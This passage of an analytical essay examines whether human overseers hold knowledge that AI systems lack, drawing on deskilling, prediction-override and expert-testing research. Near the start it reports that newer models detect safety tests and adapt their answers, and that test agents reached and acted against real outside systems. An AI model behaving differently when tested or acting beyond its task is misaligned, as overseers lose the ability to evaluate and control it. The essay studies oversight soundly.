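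*TheAgentCompany* (2024), by Xu, Song and colleagues, gave agents the records of a whole simulated software firm, with shared files, a chat system and coworkers played by language models. Some tasks required the agent to ask a coworker for a fact that was not in the files. In the first results, the best agent completed about a quarter of the tasks. One agent could not find the person it was supposed to ask, so it gave another user that person's name. These agents are two years old, so their scores are weak evidence about current ones. Even a perfect score would not show whether agents can learn the facts that nobody in a real company has written down, because somebody had to write down every fact in the simulated one.

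### Knowing whether a task is real

People who test an AI system are better placed than the system to know that the situation is a test. They invented the scenario, so they know, for example, that the customer in it doesn't exist. This advantage is valuable because a system that can't tell a test from real work can't behave well only when it is being tested.

The advantage has been getting smaller. AIAIAI.FYI's *OpenAI says newer models increasingly detect safety tests and adapt their answers* (2026) reports OpenAI's finding that its newer models can often detect when they are being tested, and may then give the answers testers expect. Inconsistent data or unrealistic responses from software tools can reveal the test. The British government's AI Security Institute, which tests models before release, reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that several of the properties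 that allow people to monitor AI systems are weakening.

Testers can also be wrong about what is real. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes four tests in which the company's models reached real outside systems. The models' instructions described a simulation, but a configuration mistake had left the test environment connected to the internet. The models found evidence that their surroundings were real but gave it too little weight. The testers were wrong about what they were supposed to know best, and the models would have done better to rely less on their instructions.

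The AI Security Institute deliberately gave agents internet access during a test of their hacking ability, and in a few runs the agents acted against real people and systems outside their task. In *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026), the institute describes this as one of several such incidents across the field. It paused its riskiest tests, tightened its controls on internet access and began monitoring tests as they ran.

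These cases also matter for ordinary oversight, because a model that has seen many invented scenarios has some reason to doubt a person who says the current one is real. Overseers could keep more of this advantage by telling models fewer untrue things, but realistic tests usually require some pretence.

### What overseers lose when they stop doing the work

So far the gap has narrowed because the AI gains knowledge, but it can also narrow because the overseer loses it. A programmer who stops writing code will eventually forget why an odd-looking line has to stay, and a new recruit who has only approved an agent's changes may never learn the reason.

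The best-known medical evidence comes from colonoscopy, in which a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) examines colonoscopies that doctors did without AI at four Polish centres, before and after the centres introduced AI to highlight possible growths on the screen. The share of patients in whom doctors found at least one adenoma fell from 28.4% in the three months before the AI was introduced to 22.4% in the three months after.

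These doctors were all experienced, so a fall of six percentage points in a few months is worrying. But the study compared two periods and did not randomly assign doctors to use AI, so changes in patients or workload might explain part of the difference. It also measured how well doctors worked alone, which is not quite the same as how well they would catch the AI's mistakes.

Aviation has a longer history of automation and offers more detailed evidence. In *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (2014), Casner, Geven and colleagues asked 16 airline pilots to fly a Boeing 747 simulator with varying amounts of automation. The pilots' hand control and instrument scanning were mostly intact, even though they rarely practised either. They had more trouble with the skills an overseer needs: keeping track of the aircraft's position without a map display, working out what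 to do next, and recognising a failed instrument. Pilots who stayed mentally engaged while the automation was flying seemed to retain these skills better, which suggests that some of the loss is avoidable.

People who learn a job with AI may never acquire the knowledge. In *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin asked 52 programmers to complete a task with a software library that was new to them, and let half of them use an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the AI group averaged 50% and the others 67%. Some people in the AI group did well, especially those who asked the assistant to explain things instead of only having it write the code. This bears on De-Arteaga and colleagues' question about call screeners who start the job with a risk score on the screen. The study covered only one short session, so we can't tell from it what a year of working this way would do.

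None of these studies measured local knowledge directly. A nurse who relies on AI for diagnosis still walks through the ward every day and will notice that a patient has stopped eating. The loss of local knowledge should be worst where people learned the facts only by doing the work, as in much office work. In those jobs, a company that keeps a human overseer for their knowledge may find after a few years that the overseer knows very little the system doesn't.

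### New facts every day

Those who expect the human advantage to last reply that better access lets a machine learn the facts that exist today, but new ones will arise. Scientific American's *Scientists Are Putting ChatGPT Brains Inside Robot Bodies* gives the example of a robot making dinner. The robot has to know what "spicy" means in that part of the world, whether there is a rice cooker on a high shelf, that Hector will be extra hungry after a workout, and that Aunt Barbara is coming tonight and can't have gluten or dairy.

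The robot could learn the first two facts once and keep them, but the facts about Hector and Aunt Barbara are new this evening, so earlier training could not have included them. This is Hayek's point about change, and I think it would still hold if the robot had better sensors.

New facts give people a smaller advantage than it may seem, however, because an AI system may have access to them too. If Aunt Barbara announced the visit in a message that the robot can read, the robot may know before Hector does. A system connected to every camera and inbox in a company will often learn of a change sooner than the overseer will. People keep their advantage only until a fact leaves a trace that the system can reach.

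There may be few such facts, but some will matter a great deal, such as a guest's allergy. The family can also use what they know without supervising the cooking, by telling the robot that Aunt Barbara is coming and letting it choose the menu.

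## The view that people should report facts and leave verdicts to the model

Some psychologists have long advised collecting what people know but letting a fixed procedure turn it into a decision. A family follows this advice when it tells the robot about Aunt Barbara's diet and lets the robot plan the dinner. These psychologists accept that people often have information a model lacks, but they doubt that people can tell when that information is a good enough reason to overrule the model.

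### Formulas against experts

The psychologist Paul Meehl made the case for this view in a 1954 book about two ways of predicting what a person will do, such as whether a prisoner will break parole. In clinical prediction, an expert thinks over the evidence and reaches a conclusion. In statistical prediction, a formula or table combines the evidence in the same way every time. Both methods can use the same evidence, including human impressions. For example, a nurse's note that a patient seems withdrawn can go into a formula as a 1 or a 0.

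*Comparative Efficiency of Informal (Subjective, Impressionistic) and Formal (Mechanical, Algorithmic) Prediction Procedures* (Grove and Meehl, 1996) pooled 136 studies that compared experts' predictions with those made by a formula. The formula was clearly more accurate in 64 studies, the expert was clearly more accurate in 8, and the two were about equal in the other 64. A gap of 60% right against 50% was just enough to count as clear. In most of the studies, the experts had all the data used in the formula and more, and the formula never used more data than the experts had.

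A 1943 study compared college counsellors' predictions of students' first-year grades with those of a formula that used only an aptitude test and school grades. The counsellors also had personality and interest tests, an eight-page form about each student's life, and an interview. Their predictions were about as accurate as the formula's for women and less accurate for men.

The counsellors' extra information may have been worthless, or they may have used it badly. Dawes, Faust and Meehl (1993), in *Statistical Prediction versus Clinical Prediction*, describe a study that distinguishes between these explanations. Pathologists examined tissue samples from patients with Hodgkin's disease, which was then untreatable, and rated each sample on nine features and on overall severity. The overall rating had little to do with how long the patients lived, but a formula that combined the nine feature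 ratings predicted survival modestly well. So the pathologists had seen useful information in the samples but combined it badly when they judged overall severity.

Experts did better than formulas in a few medical studies. In two of these, the doctors had examined the patients, and Dawes and colleagues suspect the doctors noticed things the formulas had no data on. But a later version of one of those formulas predicted survival in intensive care better than doctors did.

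### The broken leg

Meehl knew that a formula could miss something decisive. In his example, a formula gives Professor X an 84% chance of going to the cinema on Friday night. Then we learn that the professor has a broken leg and is immobilised in a hip cast, so we should obviously ignore the formula. Any one fact like this may be too rare for a formula to include, but there are so many different ones that together they could matter in a fair number of cases.

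Meehl worried that experts treat too many cases as broken legs. Grove and Meehl point out that the professor's case is easy because anyone can check that the cast is there, and everybody knows how a hip cast affects a person's plans. A parole board that overrules a formula because a prisoner seems to have found better friends can't be sure that this is true, or how much difference it would make. People also tend to remember the times they were right to overrule a formula and forget the times they were wrong.

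Dawes ran into a different problem while handling graduate admissions at the University of Oregon. The department had started screening out applicants with low grades and test scores. Without telling his colleagues, he let through some applicants who had failed the screen but had another particular strength. His colleagues rated none of them highly enough to have any chance of admission, because for each one there was someone above the cut-off with a comparable strength. A fact that looks special in one case may be common among the cases we should compare it with.

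Grove and Meehl also argue more generally that overrides tend to be wrong. When an expert and a formula agree, they are equally accurate. If experts were usually right when they disagreed with the formula, they would be more accurate overall, but the studies show that they aren't.

This argument has a gap, which Grove and Meehl acknowledge. An expert may disagree with a formula because they know a special fact, or because they weigh the same evidence inconsistently. Suppose an expert and a formula give different answers to a yes-or-no question in 200 cases. In 40 of these the expert knows a special fact, and is right 32 times. In the other 160 the expert has weighed the same evidence differently, and is right 56 times. Overall, the formula is right in 112 cases and the expert in 88. But following the expert in the 40 special cases and the formula in the rest would give 136 right answers,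 24 more than the formula alone.

So a ban on overrides could throw away useful information even where experts do worse than the formula. Grove and Meehl thought that if research confirmed this, experts should learn to overrule formulas only occasionally and on very clear grounds. They knew of no studies on the question.

The closest evidence comes from experiments in which people saw a formula's answer, or learned a simple rule, and could then try to improve on it. Dawes and colleagues report that people did worse than the formula alone in the few settings tested. In one experiment, participants tried to identify which baseball players had won an award after being told, correctly, that the candidate whose team finished higher had won 70% of the time. Those who knew a lot about baseball did worse than those who knew little, apparently because they used the rule less often.

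### Hiring managers and bail judges

Two large studies have since looked at overrides in real workplaces. Both involve simple scoring tools from before the spread of language models, so they are outdated as evidence about AI but still useful as evidence about people.

In *Discretion in Hiring*, Hoffman, Kahn and Li (2018) studied 15 firms hiring for the same kind of low-skilled service job, which half of workers leave within about three months. An online test rated each applicant green, yellow or red. The 445 managers saw the ratings but could hire whomever they liked. The test was evidently informative, because new workers stayed about 25% longer after a firm introduced it.

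Hoffman and colleagues counted an exception whenever a manager hired someone over an applicant with a better rating. On average, managers made 22% of the exceptions they could have made. Among managers at the same location with similar applicants, an exception rate one standard deviation higher went with workers staying about 6% less time. Data on hourly output, available for six of the firms, showed no sign that workers hired as exceptions were more productive. If managers made exceptions because they had learned something important in the interview, those who made more of them should have ended up with better workers.

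The researchers then compared the exceptions with applicants whom the same manager had passed over but who got a job there in a later month. Green applicants who had been passed over stayed about 14% longer than the reds hired ahead of them, but only about 4% longer than the yellows, and the 4% difference could be chance. I don't find this comparison entirely convincing, because the applicants who got a job later may have been the best of those passed over. The firms' records also left out job offers, so some apparent exceptions may have occurred because a green applicant turned the job down. Hoffman and colleagues caution that managers' private information may be worth more in skilled jobs.

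*Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023) examines how much individual bail judges in a large American city differ. These judges decide whether a defendant goes free before trial, and by law they may consider only the risk that the defendant will miss a court date or be arrested again. A points-based tool estimated that risk and recommended release or detention. Between 2016 and 2020, 62 judges decided 37,855 cases and went against the recommendation in 18% of them.

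Such decisions are hard to evaluate because nobody can see what a detained defendant would have done if released. But the court assigned cases to judges roughly at random, so the researchers could estimate this from what happened when more lenient judges released similar people. They then compared each judge with the tool at the same release rate, so that a judge who was stricter than the tool did not count as less accurate.

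The judges' discretion raised the rate of misconduct by 2.4 percentage points, or about 15%. Nine in ten judges did worse than the tool, and one in ten beat it. Nearly 70% of judges would have done better to pick their overrides at random.

The judges who beat the tool had about as much experience as the others but were much less likely to have worked in law enforcement. Both groups used the tool's inputs in much the same way, but they differed in how they used information the tool ignored. In a survey, the more accurate judges gave more weight to defendants' mental health, drug use and finances, while the less accurate judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The less accurate judges also became harsher towards low-risk defendants after hearing an unrelated case in which somebody on release had been arrested for a serious violent crime.

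Some people can therefore recognise a broken leg, but it would be difficult to base a policy on them because the estimates for individual judges were too imprecise to identify the good ones reliably. It is also unclear whether these judges would beat a current AI system. They usually decided from a written report before the hearing, so a language model could have read much of what the tool missed.

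The Allegheny County call screeners made better use of their discretion, but they were making up for a malfunctioning tool. Later evidence on bail also suggests that fewer overrides don't always help. *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2024) found that just before the vote, judges up for re-election were much more likely to follow recommendations to detain people. Their decisions soon went back to normal, and misconduct rates changed little.

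### Asking for the fact or the adjustment

If people are good at noticing things but bad at deciding what follows from them, we could ask them only for what they noticed. One reason to expect this to work is that people may give an algorithm the same weight whether or not they know something it doesn't, as Balakrishnan, Ferreira and Tong (2025) propose in *Human-Algorithm Collaboration with Private Information*.

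*Eliciting Human Judgment for Prediction Algorithms* (Ibrahim, Kim and Tong, 2021) compares two ways to get human input for an algorithm. The usual way is to ask people for their own forecast. The alternative is to ask them how much the algorithm should adjust its forecast to account for information that only they have.

Suppose a program predicts that a kiosk will sell 100 ice creams tomorrow, based on the weather and past sales. The owner knows that a school trip is coming, which should add about 20. To give a full forecast, the owner has to think about the weather and past sales as well, and will make mistakes that the program wouldn't. In a simplified version of the problem, let $A$ be the sales that the program's data imply and $B$ the effect of the school trip. The two answers are then

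$$\text{forecast} = A + B + e_A + e_B, \qquad \text{adjustment} = B + e_B,$$

where $e_A$ and $e_B$ are the owner's random errors about each part. The program knows $A$ and can subtract it from the forecast, but it can't subtract $e_A$, because it doesn't know what the error was. If both errors are independent and typically about 10 ice creams, the forecast gives the program an estimate of the trip's effect that is typically off by 14, and the adjustment gives one that is off by 10.

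Ibrahim and colleagues proved that asking for the adjustment leads to more accurate predictions if people make random errors, and makes no difference if they are perfectly consistent. The benefit grows as people get worse at using the information the algorithm already has. It shrinks as they get worse at using their private information, because neither answer is then very useful. Controlled experiments with students and paid online workers supported these conclusions.

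To suggest an adjustment, though, people have to know what the algorithm has already taken into account. That is easy when the algorithm is a formula with a short list of inputs. But an AI agent may have read thousands of documents, including the school's email about the trip, in which case adding 20 ice creams would count the trip twice. It is safer to tell the agent about the trip, because it can check whether it already has that information.

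Language models make this approach much more practical than it was in Meehl's time. His formula had no input for a broken leg, so a person had to overrule it. We could tell a language model about the broken leg in one sentence, and it would almost certainly predict that the professor won't go to the cinema.

People can't report every fact they rely on, as Polanyi's examples showed. But the pathologists could rate a tissue sample's nine features without explaining how they read it. Similarly, a site manager could rate their unease about each plan, and a model could learn from past plans how much weight to give a high rating, provided there was a record of how those plans turned out.

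### When the model itself is in doubt

All of this assumes that we have good reason to trust the model. Meehl's formulas had no aims of their own, and anyone could count how often they were right. An overseer of an AI system often still has to find out whether the system is trustworthy. Giving the system all the overseer's information may make its decisions more accurate but remove an independent check on them.

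Some invented numbers illustrate the trade-off. Suppose a model screens a company's planned actions, a few of which are harmful. In one arrangement, the overseer tells the model everything they know and the model decides. If the model is sound, it approves 2% of the harmful actions. In the other, the overseer tells the model nothing but can veto anything it approves. A sound model without the overseer's facts approves 10% of the harmful actions and the overseer vetoes half of those, so 5% get through.

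Now suppose the model may have a fault that makes it approve harmful actions whatever anyone tells it. If it does, all of the harmful actions get through in the first arrangement and half in the second. With a 1% chance of such a fault, reporting is still better: we should expect about 3% of harmful actions to get through, compared with 5.5% under the veto. With a 10% chance, the figures are about 12% and 9.5%, so the veto is better. The two are equal when the chance of a fault is a little under 6%. (These figures leave out the safe actions that the overseer would wrongly stop, which could be a serious cost if overseers are like most of the bail judges.)

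An overseer could both report facts and judge each action. This would let fewer harmful actions through than either arrangement alone if the overseer judged independently, but that is hard to do after seeing the model's recommendation. In *The Hidden Effects of Algorithmic Recommendations*, Albright studied bail judges who received algorithmic recommendations in only some cases. In marginal cases, a recommendation to be lenient increased lenient decisions by 30–40%. McKay (2025) explains in *Who decides?* that the recommendations had this effect even when the algorithm's predictions stayed the same. An overseer could avoid some of this influence by writing down a verdict before seeing the model's, and could also keep some checks hidden from the model.

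Meehl's two conditions suggest a sensible limit on the veto. An overseer could stop an action by pointing to a fact that others can check and that plainly makes the action dangerous, such as a worker standing under the load, but could not approve an action the model had rejected. Stopping an action often only delays it, whereas a manager who wrongly makes an exception hires the worse applicant. This is a reason to allow more overrides in safety work than the hiring and bail studies would support. However, a veto limited to clear facts would exclude an experienced overseer's vague unease, which may be the only warning we get if a faulty model is good at making its plans look safe.

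## How to test whether people hold information a model lacks

Whether an overseer's vague unease deserves any weight depends partly on whether it reflects information the model lacks. Comparing how often each is right doesn't settle this, because a person can be less accurate than a model and still have information it lacks, or be more accurate only because they make better use of the same information.

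### Why accuracy is the wrong thing to compare

Alur, Laine and colleagues (2023), in *Auditing for Human Expertise*, illustrate the problem with an outcome $Y$ that has two causes and some random noise:

$$Y = X + U + \epsilon_1.$$

For a hospital patient, $X$ might be what the test results show and $U$ what a doctor notices at the bedside. An algorithm sees only $X$, and makes the best prediction it can from that, which is $X$ itself. The expert sees both but uses them crudely. They notice only whether each one is positive or negative, count it as +1 or −1, and add the two together with some random error of their own:

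$$\hat{Y} = \text{sign}(X) + \text{sign}(U) + \epsilon_2.$$

In a simulation where $X$ ranges evenly from −2 to 2, $U$ ranges from −1 to 1 and both noise terms have a standard deviation of 1, the algorithm's mean squared error is 1.33 and the expert's is 2.67. Correcting the scale of the expert's predictions lowers their error only to 1.92. A hospital that could use only one of them should choose the algorithm. But the expert's predictions contain a little information about $U$. If we subtract the expert's response to $X$, multiply the remainder by one quarter and add it to the algorithm's prediction, the error falls to about 1.21.

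A second expert ignores $U$ and answers $\text{sign}(X) + \epsilon_2$, and therefore has nothing to add to the algorithm. Their mean squared error is also 2.67, so we can't tell the useful expert from the useless one by their accuracy.

### Swapping the expert's answers

Alur and colleagues' alternative, which they call ExpertTest, starts from the hypothesis that the expert adds nothing:

$$H_0: Y \perp \hat{Y} \mid X.$$

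In words, once we know $X$, also knowing the expert's judgment doesn't help us predict the outcome. This is close to Garber and colleagues' definition of redundant information, except that it concerns the expert's judgment rather than everything the expert observed. The test therefore can't distinguish an expert who saw something important and ignored it from one who never saw it.

Suppose two patients arrive at an emergency department with identical records. The doctor admits one and sends the other home, but only one turns out to need a hospital bed. If the doctor knew nothing beyond the records, the choice between them was luck, and swapping the two decisions would do no harm on average. Swapping would make the decisions worse if the doctor usually gets such pairs right.

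The test applies this idea to a whole dataset:

1. Pair up cases that are identical, or as similar as possible, on everything the algorithm sees.
2. For each pair, toss a coin. If it lands heads, swap the expert's two judgments, leaving the records and outcomes alone.
3. Work out the expert's error on the shuffled data, for instance by counting mistakes.
4. Repeat this, say, 1,000 times, and count how often the shuffled judgments do better than the real ones, breaking ties at random.

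If the shuffled judgments win in only 10 of the 1,000 rounds, the p-value is about 1%. An expert with no extra information would do this well by luck about one time in a hundred.

When judgments and outcomes are both yes or no, swapping two patients' decisions can change the number of mistakes only if the patients got different decisions and had different outcomes. Suppose there are ten such pairs, and the doctor matched decisions to outcomes correctly in nine. Under the null hypothesis, each pair is equally likely to be right or wrong, so there are 1,024 equally likely results. One has all ten pairs right, and ten have exactly nine right. The chance of nine or more is 11 in 1,024, or about 1.1%, which gives us good reason to think the doctor knew something. The chance of eight or more is 5.5%, so eight correct pairs would be much weaker evidence.

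### Doctors and bleeding patients

Alur and colleagues ran the test on 3,617 patients who came to three American hospitals with acute gastrointestinal bleeding between 2014 and 2018. Emergency doctors had to decide whether to admit each patient. A standard formula, the Glasgow-Blatchford score, rates the risk from 0 to 23 using nine facts, such as the patient's pulse, blood pressure and whether they have fainted. About 42% of the patients had a bad outcome, meaning they needed urgent treatment to stop the bleeding, died within 30 days, or went home and had to come back within 30 days.

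| Rule for admission | Share of patients admitted | Share of decisions that were right | Share of patients with a bad outcome whom the rule admits | Share of other patients whom the rule sends home |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Doctor's own decision | 86% | 55% | 99% | 24% |
| Score above 1 | 80% | 60% | 98% | 33% |
| Score above 7 | 40% | 79% | 73% | 84% |

The doctors were cautious, and a simple cut-off on the score matched or beat their accuracy. (The most accurate cut-off would send home more than a quarter of the patients who needed a bed, so no hospital would want to use it.)

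The researchers then formed 1,000 pairs of patients who were identical on all nine inputs. In 44 pairs, both the doctors' decisions and the outcomes differed, and the doctors had hospitalized the right patient in 42 of them. Chance would almost never produce this result (p < 0.001). With 100 pairs, decisions and outcomes both differed in only six. The doctors were right in five of those, but the result was inconclusive.

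So the doctors were using something outside the score's nine inputs. Alur and colleagues suggest it could be whether the patient takes blood thinners, which make severe bleeding more likely. The score doesn't include them and a patient's record may not mention them, but a doctor can ask. The score also sorts readings into bands, while the doctor sees the exact numbers, but this difference can't explain much of the result. When the researchers matched patients on the exact readings, no two were identical, but the 1,000 closest pairs were very similar, and the doctors got 36 of 42 informative pairs right.

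The test can give a false result if the paired cases are not closely matched. If one patient in a pair has a slightly faster pulse, a doctor might pick out the sicker patient from the record alone. In one simulation, Alur and colleagues gave the expert no private information and paired all 500 cases, however poor the match. The test wrongly detected private information in all 50 runs.

### Cases that no algorithm can tell apart

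Exact matching quickly gets harder as the number of inputs grows. In *Integrating Expert Judgment and Algorithmic Decision Making*, Alur, Laine and colleagues (2024) sorted 2,893 of the same bleeding patients by the nine inputs into 669 groups, most with only a handful of people. With 50 inputs, almost every patient would be in a group of one.

Alur, Raghavan and Shah (2024), in *Human Expertise in Algorithmic Prediction*, relax the requirement. Two cases needn't be identical, as long as no algorithm that we could realistically use can tell them apart. They start by choosing a class $\mathcal{F}$ of algorithms. A group of cases $S$ is then indistinguishable, up to a small tolerance $\alpha$, if every algorithm $f$ in the class satisfies

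$$|\text{Cov}(f(X), Y \mid X \in S)| \le \alpha.$$

Covariance measures how far two quantities rise and fall together. In a group of patients where every algorithm's predictions have low covariance with the disease, those predictions are only weakly related to who has it. If the expert's judgments are related to who has it, the expert is adding information that the whole class of algorithms misses.

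Suppose a set of algorithms cannot distinguish among 100 patients, half of whom are ill. Their best prediction is a 50% chance of illness for everyone, which gives a mean squared error of 0.25. A doctor then correctly labels 35 of the 50 ill patients and 35 of the 50 well ones. If we predict a 70% chance of illness for those the doctor calls ill and 30% for the rest, the error falls to 0.21. Alur, Raghavan and Shah prove that the improvement is at least four times the square of the covariance between judgment and outcome, minus $2\alpha$, where $\alpha$ limits how well the algorithms can still distinguish among the patients. Here the covariance is 0.10 and $\alpha$ is 0, so the guaranteed improvement is 0.04, equal to the actual improvement.

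One such test used 500 chest X-rays that eight algorithms and three radiologists had checked for a partly or fully collapsed lung. Overall, the radiologists were no better than the algorithms. But all eight algorithms marked the same 148 patients (29.6%) as positive, so they could not separate the ill from the healthy within that group. One radiologist cleared 43% of the healthy patients in the group while catching 84% of the ill ones.

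This isn't evidence that the radiologists had information the algorithms lacked, because both were given the same X-rays. A better algorithm could close the gap without any new data. The "true" diagnosis was also the majority opinion of five other radiologists, so the three radiologists may have done well partly because radiologists share habits. Alur and colleagues acknowledge that their method can't distinguish an expert who has extra facts from one who uses a rule outside the chosen class.

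Their other example comes closer to a difference in information. People looked at photographs of groups who had played an escape-room game and guessed which had escaped. The algorithms were given only 33 facts about each photograph, such as the number of people and their ages. The researchers' algorithm was right 72% of the time, compared with 67% for the best set of human guessers. Even so, the human guesses still helped predict the outcome within every set of photographs that simple decision trees could not tell apart. The people had probably noticed something in the photographs that the 33 facts left out, though a current model could be given the photographs too.

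An expert's extra information may also be useful in only a few kinds of case. With the bleeding patients, the researchers found seven groups that simple decision trees could not divide further. Doctors' decisions carried extra information in these groups, but using those decisions everywhere reduced the mean squared error only from 0.144 to 0.136, a difference that could be due to chance. A rule that used doctors' decisions only in the group where they seemed to add most would settle 86% of cases automatically. It would admit 54% of the patients who didn't need a bed, compared with 77% when doctors decided every case. But it would identify only 97.4% of the patients who did need one, below the 99% expected under clinical guidelines.

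### How much the information is worth

A p-value tells us whether an expert adds anything, but not how much. Guo and colleagues, whose umbrella example showed that new information can be worthless, have a measure for this. Let $D$ be one party's decisions and $V$ a signal from the other party, and let $R$ be the average payoff of an ideal decision-maker who sees only what is in the brackets. The extra value of the signal is

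$$\text{ACIV}(V; D) = R(D \cup V) - R(D).$$

The letters stand for agent-complementary information value. To apply it to an overseer, we would let $D$ be the AI's decisions and $V$ the overseer's judgments. The value is low if the overseer's judgments are unrelated to the outcome, or if the AI's decisions already reflect what the overseer knows. Amin and colleagues use a similar measure for what an AI adds to a human's information. They note that an AI which mostly summarises an X-ray has little to offer an expert who has already read it, though it might help a novice.

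Guo and colleagues tested whether the measure predicts anything about real people. They asked 421 Americans to estimate the prices of 12 houses, first alone and then with advice from one of two AI models. The models were about equally accurate, with average errors of 14.3% and 14.5%. But one model used two features of each house that the researchers had disguised from the participants with meaningless labels, so its predictions gave them more new information. In theory, its advice could improve the participants' own estimates by 4.6 percentage points, compared with 2.0 for the other model.

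In practice the difference was much smaller. Advice from the first model reduced people's errors by 6.2 points on average, and advice from the second reduced them by 6.0. These reductions can exceed the calculated values because the calculation starts by making ideal use of people's first estimates, which were far from ideal. When the screen also highlighted the features most likely to give participants new information, the reductions were 6.9 and 5.3 points. So two equally accurate advisers can differ in how much information they add, but people don't automatically benefit from the difference.

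The same measure gives better evidence about radiologists than a vote among their colleagues does. In another analysis, Guo and colleagues compared five image models with radiologists' written reports, using blood tests as the standard of truth. In all five comparisons, the reports and the model each added information to the other.

This measure also gives people credit for facts that the AI merely overlooked. *Explanations are a Means to an End* (Guo, Ustun and Hullman, 2025) describes a stricter check, which compares the best payoff attainable from the model's inputs alone with the best payoff from the inputs plus people's recorded decisions. If the second is higher, people were using something outside the inputs. But nobody can calculate the best possible use of a long document or an image exactly, so the researchers simplify such inputs by sorting them into clusters. This can discard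 details that a good model would have used, and people who noticed those details would then seem to have private information.

Even real private information may leave the best action unchanged, as in the umbrella example. In *Residual Expertise Is Not Decision Value*, Shah, Mandal and Azhar (2026) prove that the value of consulting a person equals the average loss from sticking with the model's choice after hearing them. They compared five radiologists with an X-ray model on five conditions, which gave 25 combinations of reader and condition. When both kinds of mistake counted equally, the radiologist's opinion tended to matter more to the decision on X-rays where it improved the model's prediction more, and this held in all 25 combinations. The researchers then weighted the mistakes so that acting was worthwhile only if the disease was more than five-sixths likely. In 18 of the 25 combinations,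 the radiologist's opinion now had an estimated value of zero, although the radiologists knew as much as before.

The difference between adding information and changing a decision matters when an overseer has time to review only a few cases. With equal costs and enough time to review a tenth of the X-rays, choosing the ones where the reader was most likely to change the decision achieved 88% of the largest possible gain, compared with 46% for choosing the ones where the reader was expected to add the most information.

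### Missing outcomes and changing inputs

All these methods need to know how each case turned out, and human decisions often hide that, as with the defendants whom bail judges detained. Researchers call this the selective labels problem. The bleeding study mostly avoided it because a different specialist decided who needed urgent treatment, and the hospitals could see which discharged patients returned. (They could not see patients who went to a hospital outside the system.)

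The problem is worse when the expert's decision changes the outcome. *Discretion in the Loop* (Schechtman, Brandon and colleagues, 2025) adapted ExpertTest to study college advisers at Georgia State University, where an algorithm flagged at-risk students and advisers decided how to help them. The advisers chose from 20 kinds of intervention and logged 5,269 meetings. For five of the interventions, the advisers' choice of students was related to later grades or continued enrollment in ways the algorithm's data could not explain. The advisers' notes mentioned money troubles, career plans and other personal circumstances.

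Suppose an adviser sends a student to an instructor, and the student passes. The adviser may have known that the instructor would help this student, or may have picked someone who was going to pass anyway. Schechtman and colleagues prove that records alone can't establish that an expert targeted help well, so it is necessary but not sufficient for the expert to pass the test.

A positive result also applies only to the inputs that the researchers matched on, and the bleeding study used nine. A language model that also reads the nurses' notes and the medication list might find the blood thinners, which would make the doctors' knowledge of them redundant. But if a doctor learned about them by asking and didn't write the answer down, the doctor would still know something the model doesn't. We would have to rerun the test with the larger set of inputs to find out, and matching patients gets harder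 as the set grows.

A negative result is not conclusive either. The sample may be too small, or the expert may know something important and fail to act on it. Whether people use what they know when a stronger system advises them is a separate question.

### Testing the overseers of AI agents

The closest thing to such a test so far is a small demonstration by Guo and colleagues, in which a judge had to work out whether a language model's training data had included toxic comments. The researchers could calculate how much different explanations of the model's inner workings might help the judge. However, the judge was another language model standing in for a person, so the results are not evidence of what people know.

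Researchers would first record the overseer's judgment of each proposed action before the overseer saw the agent's own assessment. They would then need to find out what happens when an action goes ahead, including actions the overseer wanted to stop. For minor actions, they could let a random share of the rejected ones through. For dangerous actions, they would need a simulated copy of the workplace, but a simulation leaves out much of the local knowledge they are trying to measure. For example, it would include a worker standing under a crane only if someone had thought to add the worker.

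An agent's inputs are also harder to define. The Glasgow-Blatchford score always uses the same nine facts, whereas an agent decides which files to open. To test for an informational advantage, we should count everything the agent could have opened or looked up as part of $X$, so that overseers get no credit for catching its lapses.

No two tasks will match on all of that. In practice, researchers could instead match actions by the agent's own estimate of how likely they are to cause harm, since ExpertTest also works when $X$ is a prediction. This would show whether the overseer improves on the agent's answer. To find out why, researchers could ask the agent to search its files again for problems, without telling it what the overseer had noticed, and count how many of the same problems it finds on its own.

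The biggest obstacle may be collecting enough cases. Suppose that 1% of an agent's actions are harmful, and that the overseer would stop half of those and 5% of the safe ones. Then 1,000 matched pairs should contain about ten in which both the judgments and the outcomes differ, and the overseer should be right about nine or ten of them. Ten such pairs are just enough for a clear result, and finding them takes 2,000 actions whose consequences we know. If only one action in 1,000 is harmful, we need about 20,000 actions. By the time an organisation had collected that many, it might well have replaced the agent with a newer one that had access to more of the organisation's records.

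For facts that overseers can put into words, a randomised experiment would be simpler because nobody would need to find matching cases. Overseers could write down anything they thought the agent might not know, and the agent would receive the note for a random half of the tasks. If it did better on those tasks, the notes gave it useful information. Unease that an overseer can't explain would still have to be tested with matching cases.

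## Whether people use what they know well when a stronger system advises them

An overseer who knows something useful can still make a worse decision after seeing a model's advice. They may follow the model in the one case where they knew better, or overrule it in the many cases where they didn't. Measuring how often this happens requires varying what people know separately from the advice they get, as a large experiment with radiologists did.

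### Radiologists with and without AI advice

Agarwal, Moehring and colleagues (2026), in *Combining Human Expertise with Artificial Intelligence*, asked 227 professional radiologists to read chest X-rays drawn from 324 past patients. In some rounds the radiologists saw only the X-ray. In others they also saw the patient's clinical history (the treating doctor's notes, vital signs and laboratory results), an AI's estimate of the chance of each condition, or both. For each patient they estimated those chances themselves and said whether they would recommend treatment or follow-up.

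The AI was CheXpert, a 2019 image classifier trained on about 224,000 X-rays. It couldn't read a clinical history, so the history gave the radiologists information that the AI lacked. To establish the right answers, the researchers asked five experienced chest specialists to read each X-ray with the history, and counted a condition as present if the specialists' average estimate of its probability was above 50%.

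By this standard the AI was more accurate than 78% of the radiologists. Given one patient with a condition and one without, it rated the patient with the condition as more likely to have it 85% of the time. An ideal combination of the AI's estimate and a radiologist's would have done so 88% of the time, so the radiologists' estimates could have improved on the AI's accuracy.

The history brought the radiologists' estimates 4.0% closer to the specialists' verdict. Their estimates were off by about 22 percentage points on average, so this was a small gain of less than one point. It may slightly overstate how much the history helped, because the specialists who set the standard had read the same history.

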